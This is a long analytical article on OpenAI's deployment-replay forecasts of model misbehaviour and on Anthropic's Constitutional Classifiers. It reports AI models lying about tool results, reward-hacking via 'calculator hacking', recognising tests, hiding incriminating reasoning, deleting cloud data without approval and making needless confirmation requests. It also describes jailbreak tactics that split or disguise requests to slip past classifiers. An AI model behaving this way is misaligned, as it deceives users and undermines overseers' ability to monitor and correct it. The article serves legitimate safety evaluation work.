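The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. Because the models were released one after another, Williams and colleagues could test forecasts for the last three.

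OpenAI tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last answer in each conversation.

Because of privacy rules, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and data from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process.

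The sample would exclude the thriller writer if he had switched off data sharing or used a Temporary Chat. People with something to hide may be more likely to do this, though the paper has no data on it. The forecast and the later check both leave out these users, so OpenAI can't learn anything about them from a close match between the two.

Removing personal details can also distort the rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a forecast that fabricated facts would rise. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software was causing false positives in this category and might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. A grader could presumably mistake a detail the software had altered for one the model had invented.

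### How the paper measures error

For two rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, Williams and colleagues define the symmetric multiplicative error as

max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁).

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×.

The ratio breaks down when a count is zero. Suppose the simulation finds no extremist answers among 200,000, and live traffic later contains 7 among 700,000. Dividing by zero would make the error infinite, although the forecast was off by only 1 in 100,000. The paper therefore applies Jeffreys smoothing, which turns *K* cases among *N* answers into the rate

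(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

The forecast becomes 0.5 / 200,001, or 0.25 per 100,000, and the realised rate becomes 7.5 / 700,001, or 1.07 per 100,000, so the error is about 4.3×. Smoothing hardly changes the rate of a common behaviour, since adding half a case to 500 raises the count by only 0.1%.

### How good the forecasts were

The method did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. That test covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over the three releases, the realised rate in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

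Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, because the models produced no extremist content on the hard prompts in any release and the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10. Saturating in this way is a real weakness in a test, but the gap in the other categories is small.

For changes smaller than 1.5×, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases, about as good as chance, and predictions from the hard prompts were right in 9. A developer can't know before release which changes will be large, so it can't tell which predictions the 12-out-of-13 record applies to.

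OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post accompanying the paper, reports a median error of 1.5× in the predicted rates. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, almost any sensible guess would correlate well, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For the published GPT-5.4 figures, guessing that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's gives a correlation of about 0.87 with the realised rates, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

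The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of forecast | Error of "same as last time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
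| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best argument for the method. The rate tripled, which OpenAI could have predicted from the simulation but not by assuming the old rate would hold.

Overall, however, the forecast did not beat the old rate. For this comparison the researchers used a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood,

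−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)],

which measures how surprising *K* cases among *N* answers would be if the forecast *p* were correct. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate the average. Fabricated facts alone cost the simulation so much that without this category it would have come out ahead.

Williams and colleagues explain the result by noting that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while their pipeline has a fixed bias. The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9. The explanation is plausible, but splitting the categories this way favours it, because where a rate has changed by at least 1.5×, the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that much.

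The simulation scored better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, the hard-prompt baseline was fairly easy to beat, because the researchers converted its results into rates by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models.

### A forecast that OpenAI revised after release

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. They describe this as before release, but their measurement window opened on March 12, "7 days after" release, which would put the release on March 5. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 had been public for over six weeks. The researchers say nobody on the team looked at the live measurements until the next day, so they call the forecasts "outcome-blinded". After looking, the team found and corrected two errors. They had miscalculated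 the hard-prompt baseline. They had also mistyped the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better.

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the old rate | p-value against the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, first registration | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after the pipeline update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after the team saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

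How much the update matters depends on what the forecasts are used to show. The April forecasts are fairly good evidence of the improved pipeline's accuracy, since the team could not adjust them to counts it hadn't seen and did not change the categories, the measurement window or the scoring rule. The main remaining risk, which seems modest, is that people who had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks made choices that happened to suit that model.

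Only the March forecasts test whether OpenAI could have predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour in time for the release decision, and they did not significantly beat either baseline. The final result against the hard prompts is also weaker than its p-value suggests, because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The team acknowledges in the paper that this result should not count as confirmatory.

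### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

In calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the trainers intended. Williams and colleagues know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They later detected calculator hacking by auditing a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

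For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, down from 11.0 in GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2. On a service with 10 million answers a day, OpenAI would have expected 170 cases daily and seen 3,520. Calculator hacking does little harm, but an underestimate of this size in a category such as help with violence could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

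To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran one more simulation, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own live traffic. The total error then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2) = [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4 → 5.2)].

In the first factor, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same on both sides, so any difference comes from the replay environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, so any difference comes from the change in what users asked. The two factors can offset each other, for instance if the environment halves a rate and the older prefixes double it.

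Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5×. Calculator hacking had a total error of 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because a simulation can't show how a model misuses a browser if the simulated browser behaves differently from the real one.

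OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can improve an environment but cannot control what users will ask. But the 5.4 → 5.4 simulation requires live traffic from GPT-5.4, so OpenAI can use it to explain an error only after release. The four models in the study are also similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a big change in what a model can do, which would also change what people ask of it.

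Traffic also shifts while a model is in service. A category's rate typically varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those months. The paper suggests drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks, which the main study did not do.

### Whether the model can recognise a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with users. Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, said the model showed awareness of being evaluated so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, according to the news site Transformer.

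Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test because real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asking whether it came from live traffic or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

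| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The simulation is very close to live traffic on the first measure and within a factor of 2.6 on the other two. GPT-5.2, which classified the transcripts, relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing homework or exploring what the model could do.

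The 26.8% rate for scheming tests largely reflects one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those transcripts, but never did so in eight of the other fourteen scheming tests. OpenAI also takes Challenging Prompts from live traffic, so recognisability is no reason to prefer simulation to them. The two measures that rely on written reasoning miss any suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down.

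### Agents and simulated tools

A chat answer depends mostly on the conversation so far, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, servers and databases. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, since it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, all from cases where they had the complete state of the code. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

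- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any network failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands that don't need outside access
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time.

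That comparison is limited by GPT-5.4's ability as a judge. When OpenAI repeated it for its next model with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated session won 42% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The stronger judge may have noticed more flaws, or the new model's sessions may have been harder to simulate. The first of the aids also helps less when the new model does something the old one didn't, which is when a developer most needs a realistic response.

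Comparing predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour is a better test of the simulation. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the simulated rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model. The company released it anyway, noting that the absolute rates were low.

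### A public version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's traffic because OpenAI can't share private conversations. They can instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat prefixes, then compared their rates of misbehavior with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The average error was 2.44×, versus 1.75× with recent private data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but it would be little help in choosing between two similar models.

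*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its live rate, even though the conversations predate the behavior. The error was below about 11× for 95% of the predictions. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have two user messages or fewer, and 3% contain only a greeting.

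Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that involve tools or longer tasks as in the remaining categories. They also report an average error of only 3.6× for the misalignment categories, which include all six, so the two figures were presumably averaged differently.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader that can't see the uncertainty in the reasoning can hardly tell that the answer conceals it.

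The public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts, in which case their agreement would provide little information about the rarer dangers Petri is meant to find.

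### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts but has not yet managed to check one under the same conditions. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of answers would count as harassment before any other safeguards acted. It described the pipeline as experimental and said its biases were sometimes significant.

The GPT-5.6 card, from July, gives forecasts for one of the family's three models, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that any bias the simulations share cancels out. It predicted that Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of answers instead of 0.05%) and about 30% fewer false claims of having finished a task. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories at once. If none of 20 categories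 had really changed, about two could still appear significant.

The card also compares rates from a simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's live rates. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. That result deserves some caution given the GPT-5.4 forecast, although OpenAI has since changed the pipeline.

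The same card should have included a check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts against live rates. OpenAI wrote that it had changed the simulation so much since making the forecasts that a fair comparison was infeasible, and that it would prioritize such checks in future. A developer that keeps improving its pipeline will face this problem with every release unless it keeps the old version of the pipeline running long enough to check its forecasts.

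The harmful content chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on challenging prompts but gives no forecast for production traffic. OpenAI did use simulation for agents, replaying more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also warns that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, so graders that rely on the reasoning may miss more misbehaviour.

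### What replay cannot find

OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. On a service with 10 million answers a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 50 times a day. If a test of a million answers found no cases, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 30 cases a day on the same service. OpenAI suggests oversampling risky prefixes and correcting for this in the estimate, but hasn't yet added this to the method.

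The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind would occur in live traffic more often than about once in 35,000 answers, and their audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. A new fault at that rate could still affect 286 answers a day in the example. The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour appearing at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

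The simulation doesn't fully capture deliberate attacks. Someone trying to get a poison recipe reads the refusal, rewords the request and tries again, but a replay stops after one answer. The old conversations contain tricks people tried on the old model, and people will look for new ones once the new model is out. The sample also excludes attackers who use the API. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, alongside the simulation.

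## Checking every exchange as it is generated: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Testing before release cannot cover every wording an attacker might try, so developers also use inline monitoring. Anthropic has published unusually full details of one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

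The system is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a person without expertise would need detailed, reliable help with nearly all of them.

### The path of one exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the version that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose the thriller writer asks Claude about a nerve agent. While Claude reads the question and writes its answer, a probe computes a score from Claude's activations at every token. In most exchanges the score stays low and nothing else happens.

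If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier. This is a separate language model, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for this one task. It reads the question together with the answer so far and produces its own score. The system then combines the two:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

Each *z* is a logit, a score that can take any value and is zero when harm and no harm are equally likely. If the combined score is too high, the answer stops.

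Suppose the system stops answers with a combined score above 0. If the probe's logit is +2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and Claude continues writing. If the classifier's logit is only −2, the score is +0.2 and the system stops the answer. The classifier can overrule the probe, but only if it is somewhat more confident. It has no effect on exchanges that the probe lets through, so the system can catch only what the probe flags.

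### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. It starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The list might allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques to produce the classifier's training examples. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples. Including allowed categories limits how often the classifier refuses harmless requests.

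The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the model's output. Anthropic first paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

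An improved version blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs.

One report from the prototype test looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software fault. The output classifier had worked, but the code that was supposed to stop flagged answers was too slow, so users still received up to 128 tokens after an answer was flagged.

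Reading inputs and outputs separately was also a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent, or get the model to word its answer so that it seemed harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. These disguises make the model less capable, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another, which suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce its capability even less.

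Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input as the model writes. The new classifier roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it took 50% more compute to run.

### How the probe scores an unfinished answer

The probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. At token *t* it takes the activations ψ(*t*) from all of the model's layers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results:

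*z*(*t*) = *W* · ψ(*t*) + *b*.

A standard function then converts the logit *z* into a probability of harm. The difficulty is training the weights so that a score computed halfway through an answer is useful.

A single odd token can get a very high score in a harmless text. During training, Anthropic therefore uses logit smoothing, which replaces each logit with the average of the last 16:

*z̄*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16.

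If one token scores +10 and the 15 before it score −4 each, the average is about −3.1, which still means harmless. Sixteen tokens that score +2 each average +2. The probe therefore needs consistent evidence. In Anthropic's tests, a 16-token window worked best, and shorter and much longer windows did worse.

When the probe is serving real users, an exponential moving average takes the place of the 16-token window:

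*m*(*t*) = (1 − *a*) × *m*(*t* − 1) + *a* × *z*(*t*),

where *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Older tokens gradually lose influence instead of dropping out after 16 steps. The reason for the change is practical. The system has to keep only one number per conversation between tokens, while a window would require it to store the last 16 scores.

The other problem is that the training labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe scores every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same discussion of a novel's plot, then one turns to making a nerve agent and the other to dialogue. The shared opening appears in training twice, labeled "harmful" once and "harmless" once. An ordinary loss function (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is lowest when the probe gives that opening a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing in it is harmful.

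Cunningham and colleagues use a softmax-weighted loss instead. They multiply the usual penalty at each token by

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z̄*(*t*)/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*(*s*)/τ),

where the sum runs over all scored tokens *s* in the exchange and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. A token with a smoothed logit of +3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. In the harmful conversation, the probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided that it gives the later part a high score. In the harmless conversation, the same weights make a single confident false alarm very expensive. That suits a system in which one flag is enough to end an answer.

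The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. Either change improved the probe, and the two together worked best. With activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers raised that figure. The probe almost matched the classifier based on Haiku and beat a separate classifier about a third of that classifier's size. It also flagged more harmless science questions, which is a good reason not to let it block answers alone. The researchers cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover very long prompts, on which probes can fail.

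Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate language models, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Two language models read the same text, while the probe uses the protected model's internal state. The researchers chose the best weights for the average on the same data they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

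### What each stage costs

Let *c* be the cost of the first stage per exchange, as a fraction of the second stage's cost, and let *e* be the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cascade costs

*c* + *e*.

Before Anthropic added the probe, it tried a cascade of two language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it, so the cascade used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second model on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of the cascade's compute, which matches the share the paper reports. Cunningham and colleagues report a 5.4-fold reduction in compute from the original exchange classifier, which also reflects a newer model and faster software. The new second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute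 as the old classifier. Combined with the cascade, that would give a reduction of 3 / 0.43, or about 7-fold, rather than 5.4, so either the reductions overlap or the inputs are rough.

With these proportions, cutting the share of escalated exchanges from 10% to 5% would have reduced total computation by only about 12%. To reduce it much further, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less computation. A probe adds very little because the protected model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, a probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

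With the probe, *c* is close to zero and *e* is about 5.5%, so the cascade uses about 0.055 times the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives 7.8, close to the roughly eightfold reduction the paper reports. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The share of exchanges escalated now determines nearly all of the compute used. On the red-team data, such a cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of the compute, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic escalates more than five times that share in production. The extra compute presumably helps catch harmful exchanges that the probe scores as only mildly suspicious.

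OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5 sorts traffic by topic first. According to the model's system card (2025), a fast classifier checks whether user messages, tool calls and answers concern biology, and a reasoning model then decides which category of biological threat, if any, the escalated material belongs to. A biology student's homework therefore goes to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm. Sorting by topic makes the first decision easier, but the cascade uses more time and computing because it sends more material to the reasoning model. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on a similar model that reasoning classifiers can take a lot of both. In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. If the two stages erred independently,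 they would together catch about 80% of harmful cases. The share is probably higher for ordinary requests, because the difficult examples included ones that an earlier monitor had missed. Precision, however, would be far lower on live traffic.

### A month of shadow deployment

Before relying on the new system, Anthropic ran it in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, so that a badly chosen threshold would have produced misleading log entries rather than interrupting thousands of conversations.

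The system flagged 0.05% of queries. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the probe would escalate about 550,000 to the second stage, where the combined score would stop about 5,000 and clear the rest, more than 99%. Sharma and colleagues had used 5,000 conversations for their estimate, but a sample of that size would contain only two or three flags at this rate, too few to measure it.

Shadow deployment can't show whether the flagged queries were harmful. Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged. The two rates are probably close in practice. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million daily requests would include 100 harmful ones. At a rate of 0.05%, the system would stop 5,000 answers a day. Even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, its precision would be only 2%,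 because the other 4,900 stopped answers would be to harmless requests.

This kind of trial also can't show how people react to being blocked. Some will give up, and others will rephrase the question until it passes, as an attacker would.

### Reading the comparison table

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The table combines their figures for red-teaming, refusals and compute use, which is given as a percentage of the previous generation's.

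| System | Computing cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
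| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute and has the lowest vulnerability rate, but it refuses about 39% more queries than the cascade of two language models and 32% more than the exchange classifier. With a lower threshold, any of these systems would refuse more queries and be harder to attack, so some of the final system's advantage in robustness may come from a stricter setting rather than a better design. Anthropic would have to compare the systems at the same refusal rate to separate the two effects. The systems also guarded different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, so they probably handled somewhat different traffic.

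Anthropic announced that refusals fell by 87% from the original system. That is the drop from 0.38%, the rate in the 2025 paper, to 0.05%. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%.

The two older figures, 0.38% and 0.073%, describe different systems. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38% increase in refusals, about 19 of 5,000 conversations, with classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When they applied the same improved method to a constitution covering all four types of weapon, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The 0.073% comes from the table's previous generation, a later pair of classifiers that also covers all four types. Anthropic set the pair's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public dataset, and measured the 0.073% during the pair's first week in production. This figure is the better baseline for judging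 the new design because it comes from the same paper and the same kind of measurement.

### What the red-teaming can show about recall

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, Anthropic's term for an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The attack took 30 hours to develop, and nobody got answers to all eight questions.

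One success in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to rank the final system above the cascade of two language models. At the cascade's vulnerability rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 successes on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. At the previous generation's rate, they would produce 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. So the final system is probably more robust than the previous generation, but its lead over the cascade could easily be luck.

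Even these estimates are generous, because they treat attempts as independent when a red-teamer may make hundreds of them to refine one idea. Before the third test, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the scoring criteria, and moved more of the reward to universal jailbreaks.

The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how hard it is to find a working attack, not how often the system misses harmful requests. An attacker who finds one can reuse it, so the system's recall for that person's requests could be close to zero. Suppose that 95 of a day's 100 harmful requests are plainly worded and the other five come from someone with a working jailbreak. A system that stops only the 95 has a recall of 95%, but the five it misses are likely to be the most dangerous.

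Red-teaming results also depend on who takes part. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak against the cascade of two language models, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The paper reports no such finding for the final system, but a well-funded attacker could bring similar resources. Live traffic can't directly show what the system misses either, because refusals count only the requests it caught, and any misses would be among the 9,995,000 answers a day that it let through.

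### Blocked requests in the 2026 models

By mid-2026 Anthropic was using the same design against hacking. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious conversations to a language model. The two scores together determine whether to block. Much security work is dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders both do it, so blocking it also affects honest users.

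When Anthropic released Opus 5, it allowed users to ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's more capable model at the time, had blocked these requests. The classifier on Opus 5 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have no access to the source code. People who do defensive work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts the blocks on vulnerability research. Companies can apply for permission to do penetration testing, in which they try to break into a system with its owner's consent.

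These changes appear to have greatly reduced how often the classifiers trigger. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* cites Anthropic's claim that they would trigger 85% less often, and reports that the trigger rate on FrontierBench, one of the benchmarks in the system card, fell from 42% to 5%.

Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

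The system sends a blocked request to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology, and the user gets that model's answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic later applied the same kind of fallback to restricted requests about developing advanced language models, according to the change log of the Fable 5 system card.

A fallback makes false positives less disruptive, so a developer can set a lower threshold for flagging than if every flag meant a refusal. But it protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help itself. The evidence on Opus 5 is mixed. Its system card reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's strongest models, on automated tests of chemical and biological ability, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still ahead. Opus 5 also has its own weapons classifiers, so a request that Fable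 5 passes on must still get through those.

In August 2026, Anthropic revised the biology classifier the same way it had built it. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the model. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic does not give the rate before or after the change, so readers cannot tell how many harmless questions still trigger a fallback.

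Users who ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should now see far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately includes requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development. Its separate verification programme gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

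## Choosing thresholds for long prompts: Google's probes for Gemini

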